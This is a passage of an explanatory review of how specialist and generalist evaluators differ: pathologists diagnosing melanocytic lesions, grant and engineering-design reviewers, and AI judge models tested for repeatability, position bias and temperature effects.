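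The difference almost disappears in an ordinary mix of cases. Elmore and colleagues cite data from a large US health plan in which 83 percent of lesions were class I, compared with 10 percent in the study. With the health plan's proportions, the figures in the table imply that both groups would match the reference diagnosis about 83 percent of the time. But in every hundred biopsies, general pathologists would underrate about ten lesions and overrate seven, while dermatopathologists would underrate about eight and overrate ten. Underrating a lesion can leave a melanoma untreated, while overrating one can lead to unnecessary surgery.

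Because class I is so common, this result depends heavily on the 3.2-point difference in that row, which could be due to chance. If the two groups were equally good at recognising ordinary moles, the dermatopathologists would be about two points ahead overall. Either way, a test based on routine biopsies would miss most of the 13-point gap found on the harder set.

### More discerning or more suspicious

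The dermatopathologists could have gained their advantage simply by giving more severe diagnoses. Pathologists in this study underrated the severity of lesions far more often than they overrated it, so anyone quicker to suspect cancer would have matched the reference diagnosis more often.

At the boundary between class II and class III, general pathologists placed 37.5 percent of the class III lesions in class III or higher, and wrongly placed 10.8 percent of the class II lesions there. For dermatopathologists, the published totals imply about 59 and 15 percent. Both figures are higher, so the specialists were more suspicious than the general pathologists.

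Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgments, separates suspicion from discrimination:

*d′* = z(share of class III lesions rated III or higher) − z(share of class II lesions rated III or higher)

Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. Someone who becomes more suspicious without becoming more discerning raises both percentages, and *d′* stays the same. The general pathologists' *d′* is about 0.92 and the dermatopathologists' is about 1.25. If the general pathologists had lowered their threshold until they caught 59 percent of the class III lesions, they would also have overrated about 24 percent of the class II lesions, compared with 15 percent for the specialists. By this estimate, specialist training goes with better discrimination as well as a lower threshold for suspicion.

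Researchers later added another 151 dermatopathologists to the original 187 pathologists and confirmed the difference in threshold. Given the same case, pathologists with specialist training had 2.6 times the odds of making a higher-grade diagnosis and almost twice the odds of diagnosing invasive melanoma. The difference in invasive melanoma diagnoses disappeared when the researchers grouped thin melanomas with no dividing cells, which carry a low risk of spreading, with the less severe diagnoses.

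It is hard to say whether the lower threshold is a bias or a skill. The three people who set the reference diagnosis were also dermatopathologists, so the specialists may have matched them partly because they shared the same habits. Elder and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how the lesions would have developed, and that the panel's opinion is an imperfect substitute. If many of the thin melanomas would never have caused harm, the panel and the specialists were making the same mistake.

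Elmore and colleagues checked their results against two other standards, the most common diagnosis among the specialist participants and the most common among all participants. Whichever standard was used, pathologists disagreed with it more than 40 percent of the time in classes II, III and IV. The middle classes are therefore hard by all three standards, though each standard is based on opinions about slides and not on independent facts about the patients.

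### Training, caseload and second opinions

General pathologists examine tissue from many parts of the body, so the share of their work that involves melanocytic lesions is a fairly direct measure of how broad their practice is. Pathologists who spent less than 10 percent of their work on these lesions matched the reference diagnosis 46 percent of the time. Those who spent 10 to 24 percent matched it 54 percent of the time, and those who spent 25 percent or more matched it 60 percent of the time.

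Much of this difference may come from training, since 66 percent of the general pathologists were in the lowest caseload group, compared with 5 percent of the dermatopathologists. When Elder and colleagues considered training, experience and caseload together, dermatopathology training raised the odds of a correct diagnosis by 41 percent. Having more than 10 percent of one's cases in the field raised them by 14 percent, though that increase could be due to chance. Caseload no longer improved reproducibility once the researchers accounted for training and years of experience.

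That suggests a well-trained pathologist could take on a broader range of work without losing much accuracy. It is not strong evidence, because so few dermatopathologists had a broad caseload. Training was also not assigned at random, so people with a good eye for skin lesions may have been more likely to choose it. Longer experience is unlikely to explain the specialists' advantage, since they had generally been reading such lesions for fewer years than the general pathologists.

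Piepkorn and colleagues tested whether extra opinions reduce diagnostic errors, which matters to hospitals that have too few specialists and might consult more general pathologists instead. They combined the readings of every possible group of three pathologists who had examined the same slide, using the majority diagnosis, or the middle one if all three differed. Across all the pathologists, this lowered the error rate only from 47.9 to 44.8 percent. Overrating fell from 6.3 to 3.1 percent, but underrating remained at about 42 percent.

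Overrating mostly came from individual errors, which the other two readers could outvote, but underrating was so common in the middle diagnostic classes that the other two often made the same mistake. Second opinions worked best when all three readers were dermatopathologists, but even then they did not solve the problem for thin melanomas and those confined to the surface layer.

Second opinions in hospitals can change more diagnoses. *Second Diagnostic Opinion by Experienced Dermatopathologists* describes 121 lesions that two specialists at a melanoma unit reviewed after other pathologists had diagnosed them. Their diagnosis differed from the original in 56 percent of cases. But the specialists also used clinical findings and magnified images of the skin's surface, and worked with a team of cancer doctors. This extra information may explain part of the difference, so studies that give everyone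 the same slides are more useful for measuring expertise.

The US study has the opposite weakness. Its pathologists had a single slide per case and could not order further tests or consult a colleague, so they may do better in practice. The study also can't show the kind of bias that affects grant reviewers who judge work close to their own, since pathologists have no personal interest in which of two lesions is malignant.

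### Where specialists disagree with each other

In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma*, Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025) had eight experts with a median of 34 years' experience review 792 suspicious lesions from eight German university hospitals. All eight agreed on 64 percent of the moles but only 14 percent of the non-invasive melanomas, which are still confined to the surface layer. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.74 for moles and 0.43 for non-invasive melanomas.

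The panel's final diagnosis differed from that of the hospital's own pathologist in 118 cases, or 15 percent. The experts were unanimous in only 11 of these, so most of the hospital pathologists' apparent errors were on lesions that also divided the experts. The hospital pathologists disagreed with the panel on about 3 percent of the lesions where the experts were unanimous and 29 percent of those where they were not.

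Some of the disagreement among the experts came from different thresholds rather than random error. One expert diagnosed non-invasive melanoma in 4.7 percent of the lesions, and another in 18.6 percent. For the 72 lesions with no majority diagnosis, Haggenmüller and colleagues let the most experienced expert decide. Of all the experts, that one diagnosed invasive melanoma most often and non-invasive melanoma least often. The reference diagnoses for the hardest lesions therefore depend on one specialist's threshold, and a specialised judge model trained on them would probably learn that threshold.

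## Reviewers close to and far from the field: grants and engineering designs

A scientist reviewing a grant proposal, unlike a pathologist reading a slide, may be judging a rival or an ally. This makes grant review a good place to look for both suspected effects of specialisation, which are finer distinctions between proposals and more bias. Reviewers for the same funder range from people who work on exactly the proposed topic to people from a neighbouring field. Research also produces papers and citations, so researchers can sometimes check years later whether reviewers backed the right projects.

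The evidence is incomplete because funders mostly learn what happened to the projects they funded. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* reports that review scores at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, are poor predictors of results. But reviewers rated all the funded projects highly, so these may differ too little in quality for any score to predict much. A convincing study needs either a measure of quality that also covers rejected applications or a design that doesn't require such a measure.

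### Random assignment at a medical school

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) redesigned the first stage of a US medical school's grant competition for research on endocrine (hormone-related) disease. Scientists submitted 150 proposals, about six pages long on average. Each of 142 researchers at the school scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, which produced 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. The evaluators worked alone and did not know who had written the proposals.

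To measure how close each evaluator was to each proposal, a trained librarian tagged the proposals with keywords from the vocabulary that the US National Library of Medicine uses to index papers. The evaluators' own publications already carried such keywords. Closeness is then the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers:

closeness = (*p* · *e*) / (|*p*| × |*e*|)

Here *p* has a one for every keyword that applies to the proposal and a zero for every other, and *e* counts the evaluator's papers under each keyword. For a proposal tagged "diabetes" and "genetics", an evaluator with three papers on diabetes and four on genetics has a closeness of 0.99, while one with three on diabetes and four on imaging has 0.42. Boudreau and colleagues converted these scores into percentiles of distance, from the closest pairs to the most distant.

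Closer evaluators gave lower scores. Those who had never published on endocrine disease scored proposals 0.37 points higher on average than those who had. Among proposals scored by the same evaluator, going from the closest percentile to the most distant raised the score by 0.86 points (standard error 0.33), a difference that can't be explained by specialists being more severe in general. The effect is moderate, at about half the standard deviation of 1.7 that remained in the scores after accounting for differences between proposals and between evaluators.

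In the score model, an evaluator's closeness to the field changed the offset. Boudreau and colleagues found no sign that it changed the size of the error, since distant evaluators' scores were no more scattered than those of close evaluators. This is surprising if one expects people who know less about a field to score less consistently. The finding doesn't show which group is better at telling strong proposals from weak ones, because that depends on the slope, which nobody could estimate without knowing the quality of these proposals.

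Boudreau and colleagues argue that close evaluators are more discerning. When they ranked the proposals by the closest evaluator's score alone, the average proposal moved 32 places from its rank under all the evaluators. Any single evaluator would have moved it about as far, because differences between proposals explained only 26 percent of the variation in scores. With normally distributed scores, that implies a shift of about 34 places for an evaluator picked at random. Their better evidence comes from adjusting the experts' scores for each expert's usual severity and for the effect of distance. This made the experts' ranking of the strongest proposals less like the group's. If the adjustment removed noise, the remaining difference may be real insight, but this is an indirect argument.

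Reviewers may be harsher on work close to their own because they see more of its faults. Anyone in medicine can see that a disease matters, but perhaps only someone who has used a particular test knows that it will fail in these patients. Rivalry is another possible explanation. Boudreau and colleagues reject it because scores fell smoothly with closeness instead of dropping suddenly for the nearest work, and because nearby proposals did not fare worse when they were also novel and so more threatening. The smooth decline is reasonable evidence against rivalry, but the novelty result is weak because its standard error, about 1.1 points, was larger than the whole effect of distance.

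### Lower scores for new combinations

Boudreau and colleagues also measured each proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, which then indexed about 21 million articles. By their main estimate, the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points lower than the least novel one. The penalty fell mostly on the most novel fifth of proposals, and among the least novel proposals, a little more novelty raised scores.

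This finding is much less secure than the one about closeness, partly because novelty, unlike reviewers, can't be assigned at random. The estimate uses only the 689 scores for proposals from inside the university, where the authors' records were available, and it depends on adjusting for the topic, the author's publications and the layout of the proposal. Without the adjustments, the penalty was 0.25 points, with a standard error of 0.20. Boudreau and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that adding controls generally made the penalty larger. A sceptic could reply that a result which appears only after adjustment depends on having chosen the right adjustments. Very novel projects may also be worse investments on average, in which case lower scores would be justified.

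### Separating bias from information at the NIH

Li (2013), in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, asked directly whether the knowledge of close reviewers is worth their bias. Li starts from a model in which a reviewer advises a committee. The committee wants to fund an application only if its expected quality exceeds *U*, the value of spending the money elsewhere. If the application is related to the reviewer's own work, the reviewer knows more about its quality but also gets a private benefit *B* when it wins. The reviewer therefore recommends a related application when:

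expected quality > *U* − *B*

Bias lowers the bar for related applications, or raises it if the reviewer sees them as competition and *B* is negative. Information makes the estimate on the left more accurate. If *B* is too large, the committee can't trust the reviewer's advice and so can't use the reviewer's knowledge.

The two effects are distinguishable because bias helps or harms all related applicants alike, while information helps the strong ones and hurts the weak ones, whom a less informed reviewer might have overrated. The funding chances in this table are invented to show the pattern.

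| Reviewer | Strong applicant | Weak applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 30% | 10% |
| Related, with better information only | 35% | 5% |
| Related, with bias only | 33% | 13% |
| Related, with both | 38% | 8% |

In the last row, bias makes the average chance three points higher than for applicants with an unrelated reviewer. The reviewer's information widens the gap between strong and weak applicants from 20 points to 30.

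In real data, bias is harder to separate from information, because better information can also raise the average when the bar is high. Suppose a committee funds only applications it expects to be at least one standard deviation above the mean. If its information explains half of the variance in quality, about 8 percent of applications will pass. If it explains 80 percent, about 13 percent will pass, even with no favouritism. Analysts have to account for the height of the bar before treating the average gain as bias.

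Li applied this reasoning to almost 100,000 NIH applications. To measure the quality of both funded and rejected applications, Li matched each application's title to papers the applicant published soon afterwards, too soon for the grant to have paid for the work, and counted those papers' citations. This is possible because applicants for large NIH grants have often nearly finished the research they propose.

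Li counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant in the previous five years. Better scientists attract more citations, so a simple comparison would confuse the effect of being related with the effect of being good. NIH committees have permanent members, who serve for four years, and temporary members. The two groups have similar scientific qualifications, but the permanent members have more influence. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same total number of members but by different numbers of permanent members. Two such applicants are probably about equally well known, but the one cited by more permanent members is related to more influential reviewers. The method assumes that, once the total is fixed, the mix of permanent and temporary members who cited an applicant is unrelated to the applicant's quality.

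Each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1 percent, for example from 20 percent to about 20.6 percent. Reviewers were therefore biased in favour of related work, but they also judged its quality more accurately. By Li's estimate, the link between quality and funding was over 50 percent stronger for applicants with at least one related permanent member, although a later version of the study (2015) apparently put the increase at 30 percent. Treating related applicants as if they were unrelated would have removed both the bias and the added accuracy, and lowered the quality of NIH-supported research, measured by later publications and citations, by two to three percent.

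The benefit of expertise thus only weakly outweighs the bias. The 3.1 percent gain from a related permanent member equaled the gain from a quarter of a standard deviation in quality, so quality, as Li measured it, had a very small effect on who got funded. Either the committees were poor at finding good research or citations are a poor measure of it. If citations are a poor measure, the two to three percent estimate is also less certain.

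### Harshness towards nearby work, or favour

Boudreau and colleagues found that close reviewers are harsher, and Li found that related reviewers help an applicant. Blinding is the obvious explanation for the difference. The medical school's evaluators could not favour a friend or a respected colleague because they didn't know who had written the proposal, whereas NIH reviewers knew.

Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016) partly test the blinding explanation in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*. They analysed 1,450 reviews of 725 biomedical applications to an unnamed funder. Reviewers knew the applicants' names, did not discuss the applications, and rated their own expertise on each one. If blinding were the whole explanation, the more expert reviewers should have been more generous, or at least no harsher.

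Reviewers with more expertise gave harsher scores, by 0.15 points on a five-point scale for each standard deviation of expertise. Gallo and colleagues estimated the effect across the full range of expertise at 0.84 points, but few reviewers were near the low end of that range, as 90 percent rated themselves at least fairly expert.

Names still seemed to matter. The published coefficients can be added up to show how many points harsher a reviewer became with each extra standard deviation of expertise, depending on the seniority of both people.

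| | Senior applicant | Junior applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Senior reviewer | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Junior reviewer | 0.24 | 0.40 |

Expert reviewers were most lenient when both they and the applicant were senior scientists. Gallo and colleagues suggest that reviewers who know an applicant's record use it to excuse weaknesses in the method. In the blinded study, where reviewers could not know the record, the reviewer's seniority made no clear difference.

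The studies most likely disagree because they measured different kinds of closeness. Boudreau and colleagues measured closeness to a topic, and Gallo and colleagues asked about much the same thing. Li measured whether a reviewer had cited the applicant, which often means knowing their work and finding it useful. Knowing the topic could make reviewers harsher, while respect for the applicant could make them kinder. The members of an NIH committee all work around a common theme, so their closeness to the topic varies less and the effect of a personal connection would be easier to see.

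Discussion may also contribute. An NIH reviewer who likes an application can argue for it to the rest of the committee, and a permanent member may be especially persuasive. Evaluators in the other two studies had no committee to persuade.

Gallo and colleagues' evidence is limited because reviewers were not assigned at random and most reviewed only one application. The study therefore can't compare the same reviewer's scores for near and distant work, as Boudreau and colleagues did. People confident enough to call themselves top experts may be harsher whatever they review. The organisers also screened out conflicts of interest, which would have removed some of the reviewers most likely to favour an applicant. A better test would use one set of applications, hide the applicants' names from a random half of the reviewers, and record how close each reviewer is to the topic and whether they have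 cited the applicant.

Like any difference in severity, this harshness matters most when a specialist reviews one proposal and someone from a neighbouring field reviews its competitor. Boudreau and colleagues suggest correcting scores for each reviewer's distance from the proposal as well as their usual severity. Li's result is a reason not to exclude close reviewers altogether.

### Whether closer reviewers agree more

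Gallo and colleagues found that pairs of reviewers with higher expertise in a proposal's topic agreed about as often as pairs with lower expertise. If specialists see the quality of a proposal more clearly, they should agree more often. Pairs with higher expertise agreed that a top application deserved funding 33 percent of the time, and pairs with lower expertise 35 percent. For the weaker applications, the figures were 82 and 81 percent. Scores differed slightly more within the more expert pairs.

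A much larger study points the same way. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. Before the analysis, they predicted that hand-picked outside experts would agree more than ordinary panel members, who often score applications outside their own field. Instead, the experts disagreed about 15 percent more. The difference is 0.09 points on a seven-point scale, and the funders may have sent their most complicated applications to outside experts. The result is therefore not strong evidence that expertise causes disagreement, but it does count against the idea that hiring specialists is an easy way to make reviews consistent.

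Reviewers who disagree more are not necessarily worse at telling strong applications from weak ones. Hesselberg and colleagues measured how far each score was from the average for that application, which makes reviewers who use little of the scale look better. Reviewers for the Foundation Dam were on average 0.54 points from the mean, compared with 1.00 for the Kavli Trust. But the reliability of a single review was lower at Dam (0.18) than at Kavli (0.26), because Dam's reviewers gave nearly every application a similar score.

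This may also help explain why agreement between reviewers was unusually high for the European Union's Marie Curie research fellowships and grants. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, which reports this result, suggests that the high quality of the proposals may be part of the reason.

### Forty-three reviewers and twenty-five applications

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the NIH review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. The reviewers did not agree about the quality of the applications in either their scores or their written comments. Pier and colleagues concluded that an application's outcome appeared to depend more on the reviewer than on the research.

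*Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, an earlier presentation by two of the researchers (Carnes and Pier, 2017), quantifies this using Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Comparison | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Individual reviewers | 0.08 |
| Members of the same panel after discussion | 0.67 |
| Different panels after discussion | −0.05 |

Discussion increased agreement within panels but not between them. A funder that saw only one panel's final scores would think its reviewers had found the right answer, even though another panel would have reached a different one.

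The researchers attributed the disagreement partly to differences in how reviewers turn criticisms into scores. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, a University of Wisconsin article (Hamilton, 2018), quotes one of them as saying that reviewers are internally consistent but translate the number of weaknesses into a score in different ways. Correcting for each reviewer's general severity may not help much. When Hesselberg and colleagues did this with the Norwegian data, disagreement fell by only about 1.5 percent, and most of the disagreement concerned particular applications.

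These results don't show that grant reviewers are guessing, because the reviewers had no bad applications to agree about. The NIH had funded all 25, some immediately and the others after revision, as Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding* explains. Suppose two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.23 across a full range of applications, as in Gallo and colleagues' study. If the variance in quality were a fifth as large and the reviewers' errors stayed the same, the correlation would drop to about 0.06. The correlation for the 25 applications was close to that, so their reviewers may have been no worse than others.

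Still, a funder with money for fewer than one in six applications mainly needs reviewers to separate the excellent from the good. Experienced reviewers failed to do this when Pier and colleagues tested them on such hard cases. The study had no group from outside the field, so whether generalists would have done any worse remains unknown.

### Experts in two fields, one field or neither

Many projects draw on more than one field, so a reviewer can be close to one part of a proposal and far from another. Designing a robotic arm for a spacecraft, for example, requires knowledge of both robotics and aerospace. The discussion above leaves this out by treating closeness as a single scale.

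NASA had held public contests to design such an arm for Astrobee, a free-flying robot that does routine jobs on a space station. *When Does Project Feasibility Drive Technological Innovation?* (Lane, Szajnfarber and colleagues, 2023), an early draft of the study, describes how 374 people recruited through a freelancing website judged 101 of the designs. Each person rated ten randomly assigned designs from 1 to 7 on novelty, feasibility and overall quality. Robotics experts had at least two years of experience and had passed a technical test. Anyone who reported having worked in aerospace or defence counted as an aerospace expert, a much looser standard.

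Experts in either field rated the designs about 0.4 points less feasible than other evaluators did. Close reviewers were also harsher in the grant studies, but the design evaluators earned $25 and were probably not the designers' rivals.

Lane and colleagues then estimated how much one extra point for feasibility or novelty added to an evaluator's rating of overall quality. The figures for experts in both fields are rough because they combine coefficients from separate versions of the analysis.

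| Evaluator | Weight on feasibility | Weight on novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Expert in neither field | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Expert in robotics | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Expert in aerospace | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| Expert in both | 0.68 | 0.31 |

Experts in one field cared more about feasibility and less about novelty than outsiders did. Lane and colleagues conclude that knowing both fields weakens this preference, but their test shows only that the combined effect of the two kinds of expertise is smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Experts in both fields gave feasibility an estimated weight of 0.68, which is well below the sum of about 0.87 but hardly different from the 0.71 for experts in one field. The group of experts in both was also small, since only 13 percent of the evaluators, or about 49 people, had any aerospace experience.

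The published article, *Beyond feasibility filters* (2026) in the *Strategic Management Journal*, uses 354 evaluators and makes a better case. Experts in both fields gave higher novelty ratings than experts in one, and similar feasibility ratings. Evaluators from adjacent fields gave higher ratings for both novelty and feasibility. People and a language model together analysed 3,007 comments, and the results suggest that evaluators first ask whether a design could work and then whether it would improve the whole system. According to the article, experts in both fields were better at recognising such improvements.

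Two people can therefore both be called broad and judge quite differently. An engineer who has worked in robotics and aerospace is broad because they have two specialisms, which makes them more of a specialist for this arm than somebody who knows only one of the fields. A software developer with experience of many industries is also broad but has no special training in either field, and only the developer is a generalist evaluator in the sense used here. A study that grouped both kinds of people together and compared them with robotics experts could find that breadth helps, harms or makes no difference, depending on how many of each it recruited.

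Even the evaluators who were expert in neither field had relevant knowledge. In the draft study, people without aerospace experience got 59 percent of the robotics questions right, when guessing would have earned 20 percent. The experiment compares specialists with technically educated people from neighbouring fields. Similarly, the medical school's evaluators were all accomplished medical researchers. Neither study shows how a layperson would do.

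The NASA experiment also can't show whose ratings were correct, because the researchers compared opinions with one another and did not build the arms to see which worked. A higher novelty rating from an expert in both fields may reflect better recognition of a good idea, or just more enthusiasm. It would help to have prototype tests of the designs, or at least ratings from engineers who had studied them for weeks.

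An evaluator's role may matter as well as their knowledge. *Do you see what I see?* (2025), which includes 11 months of data from an international firm's platform for new ideas, found that expertise and being the decision-maker have contrasting effects on whether evaluators select novel ideas. The freelancers only gave advice, and NASA managers with the same training might choose differently when they have to answer for a failure.

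*Beyond feasibility filters* recommends that organisations use experts in one field to screen designs for feasibility, and then experts in both fields to look for improvements that span the two. One risk is that the single-field experts may undervalue an unfamiliar design whose advantages lie in the other field, and reject it before anybody who knows both fields has seen it. An organisation could reduce this risk by having the first group reject only designs with a specific fault that they can name, and pass doubtful ones on to the second group.

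## The same tests applied to AI judges: repeats, swapped order and panels

The tests used on human experts can also be used on AI judges. A tester can repeat an item by sending the same prompt in a new session, where the model has no record of its previous verdict. Swapping the order of the two answers tests for order effects, and sending the same item to several models creates a panel.

Software that stores a model's responses may return the stored copy instead of running the model again, which would make any judge look perfectly consistent. Temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word, also affects how consistent a judge looks. At temperature 0, the model takes the most probable word every time.

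### Twenty-one judges

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 AI judges made by nine providers. They used three benchmarks (standard sets of test items). MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons between chatbot answers, with votes from human experts. JudgeBench has 350 harder items on subjects such as mathematics and coding, labelled by which answer is correct rather than which one people preferred. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, but the researchers ran no repeats on it.

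Seventeen of the judges each went through MT-Bench and JudgeBench three to five times, with the answers in both orders and at temperature 0. Test-retest reliability is Krippendorff's alpha across the runs, so a score of 1 means the judge always repeated its verdicts. The table also gives each judge's position flip rate and, in the last column, its kappa with the correct JudgeBench labels.

| Judge | MT-Bench test-retest | MT-Bench flip rate | JudgeBench test-retest | JudgeBench flip rate | JudgeBench kappa |
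|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 0.979 | 36.7% | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.2% | 0.915 | 21.9% | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.959 | 12.7% | 0.896 | 38.0% | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.954 | 7.7% | 0.892 | 25.3% | 0.28 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.888 | 18.1% | 0.878 | 15.6% | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 11.4% | 0.933 | 10.5% | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 0.974 | 2.2% | 0.88 |
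| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5% | 0.978 | 2.0% | 0.84 |
| Average of 17 judges | 0.944 | 9.9% | 0.913 | 17.3% | 0.59 |

Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, was the most repeatable judge on both benchmarks, yet it changed its verdict on 19 percent of MT-Bench pairs and 37 percent of JudgeBench pairs when the answers swapped places. To see how much of this is random error, one can turn alpha back into a rate of disagreement:

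alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

If a judge gives two verdicts about equally often, chance disagreement is 50 percent, so Qwen's alpha of 0.979 on JudgeBench means that two runs with the answers in the same order disagree on about 1 percent of pairs. Almost all of its flips after a swap therefore come from the order of the answers. Minimax M2.7's reruns disagree on about 6 percent of JudgeBench pairs, and swapping the answers changes its verdict on 16 percent, so a rerun without a swap would produce more than a third as many flips.

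A judge can therefore be both repeatable and biased. For example, a judge that always chose the first answer would have perfect test-retest reliability and a flip rate of 100 percent.

The flip rate is also a much better guide to accuracy than test-retest reliability. Across the 17 judges, flip rate correlates with kappa on JudgeBench at −0.89, while test-retest reliability correlates with it at only 0.32. Part of the flip rate's correlation is automatic, because when only one answer is correct, a judge that flips must be wrong in one of the two orders. Qwen 3 8B flipped on 37 percent of pairs, so its average accuracy across the two orders couldn't exceed about 82 percent. It scored 64.5 percent, which suggests that about half of its errors were unrelated to order.

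Two of the study's other figures need more caution. Norman and colleagues define position bias as how far one position's share of wins is from 50 percent, and they report 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B on MT-Bench. Without ties, a flip rate of 18.9 percent could raise one position's share to at most 59.5 percent, a bias of only 0.095. Ties or a different calculation may explain the larger figure.

They also report that raw agreement with MT-Bench's human votes exceeds kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points, and attribute this to chance agreement, but chance can't explain a gap that large. With three equally common verdicts, raw agreement of 85 percent would give a kappa of about 0.77, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's kappa was 0.51. The raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them. Much of the gap may arise because AI judges are bad at predicting when people will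 call a tie.

The researchers also switched off or limited the built-in reasoning of models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so these models may judge differently in ordinary use.

### Why flip rates depend on the task

The average flip rate was higher on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, but this doesn't have to mean that the judges' preference for one position grew. Suppose a judge adds a fixed bonus to whichever answer comes first. Without random error, the bonus decides the verdict only when the gap between the judge's scores for the two answers is smaller than the bonus:

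flip rate = share of pairs where |gap| < bonus

If the gaps are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points, a 1-point bonus flips about 16 percent of pairs. With a standard deviation of 2 points, it flips about 38 percent. A judge with a low slope scores most pairs nearly equal, so it flips often even if its bias is small. This would also help explain why inaccurate judges flip more.

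Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less on JudgeBench, the harder benchmark, than on MT-Bench. They flipped on seven or eight JudgeBench pairs, when their MT-Bench rates would have produced twelve or thirteen. The difference is small and some of it may be chance, but it makes sense. Many MT-Bench answers differ mainly in matters of taste, whereas a JudgeBench item has a correct answer, and the choice isn't close for a model that can work that answer out. The same item can therefore be hard for one judge and easy for another.

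A model can appear much more biased on one task than on another. GPT-OSS-120B, a model that anyone can download, flipped its verdict on 5 percent of MT-Bench pairs and 12 percent of JudgeBench pairs. On pairs of summaries, *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports a rate of 24 percent for this model and 53 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1, where tossing a coin would give 50 percent. The judges in that test couldn't declare a tie, even when two summaries were similar.

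Claude Haiku 4.5 had only a small position bias on MT-Bench. On summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 comparisons in which the model's verdicts in the two orders conflicted. The model chose the summary shown second both times in 794 of them, and the summary shown first both times in only one.

These three models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that position bias has almost disappeared from the general-purpose judges of 2026, although sentiment and authority still affect them. But Norman and colleagues found that GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, flipped on more than 10 percent of pairs on both benchmarks with its reasoning switched off. Swapping the answers on the actual task is safest, because a low flip rate on a public benchmark may not carry over.

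### Much lower repeat agreement

AI judges look far less repeatable in *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025), which ran three open-weight judges three times each with the same prompts. One task was to decide whether a summary was consistent with its source article, and another was to compare chatbot answers from MT-Bench. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha across the three runs.

| Judge | Summaries | MT-Bench |
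|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (a smaller, distilled version) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Even Qwen 3 32B gave the same MT-Bench verdict in all three runs only 61 percent of the time. By contrast, the least repeatable judge in Norman and colleagues' study had an alpha of 0.888 on MT-Bench.

Temperature probably explains much of the gap, because Haldar and Hockenmaier used 0.6 and Norman and colleagues used 0. If a model gives one verdict a probability of 95 percent, two random draws will agree about 90 percent of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). At 60 percent, they will agree only 52 percent of the time. At temperature 0, a judge that picks the more probable verdict will repeat it in both cases, so repeated runs won't show that the second decision was close.

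Other studies found that temperature had a large effect on repeatability. In the essay-marking study *LLM Judges as Raters*, the sampling temperature accounted for 38 to 100 percent of the variation between an AI judge's repeated scores, depending on the judge, but each judge's average severity hardly changed. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) had a judge score 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The typical standard deviation of its repeated scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. At all three temperatures, its average scores had a correlation of about 0.88 with the intended order of the responses.

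The choice of model also matters a great deal. Haldar and Hockenmaier used the same temperature for all three judges and still found big differences between them. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports a roughly 40-fold spread in stability between judges, which changed their verdicts most often on pairs that were nearly tied.

Consistency also depends on the task. In *ListQA* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B checked lists of facts at temperature 0.7, slightly higher than in *Rating Roulette*, and gave 86 to 90 percent of the answers the same score in all five runs. Matching facts leaves much less room for doubt than comparing two conversations. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that the instability of two Qwen3 judges' verdicts on pairs was between 0.12 and 0.16 on an easy set and between 0.38 and 0.42 on a hard set. Changing the temperature from 0.1 to 0.9 made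 almost no difference on either set.

The scoring format may also have lowered the figures in *Rating Roulette*. On MT-Bench, the judges wrote a short explanation before giving a verdict, so a random difference early in the explanation could affect the result. They could also declare a tie, which adds another way to disagree. When they scored summaries from 1 to 5, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 were quite repeatable on coherence and factual consistency but not on fluency, so a judge's repeatability can depend on which quality it scores, even when the summaries are the same.

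Setting the temperature to 0 is the obvious remedy. Haldar and Hockenmaier warn that this makes judges less accurate, but their evidence is weak. On the summary task, accuracy fell by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, no more than it typically varied between runs. Taking the majority verdict of three runs helped more clearly, raising accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points.

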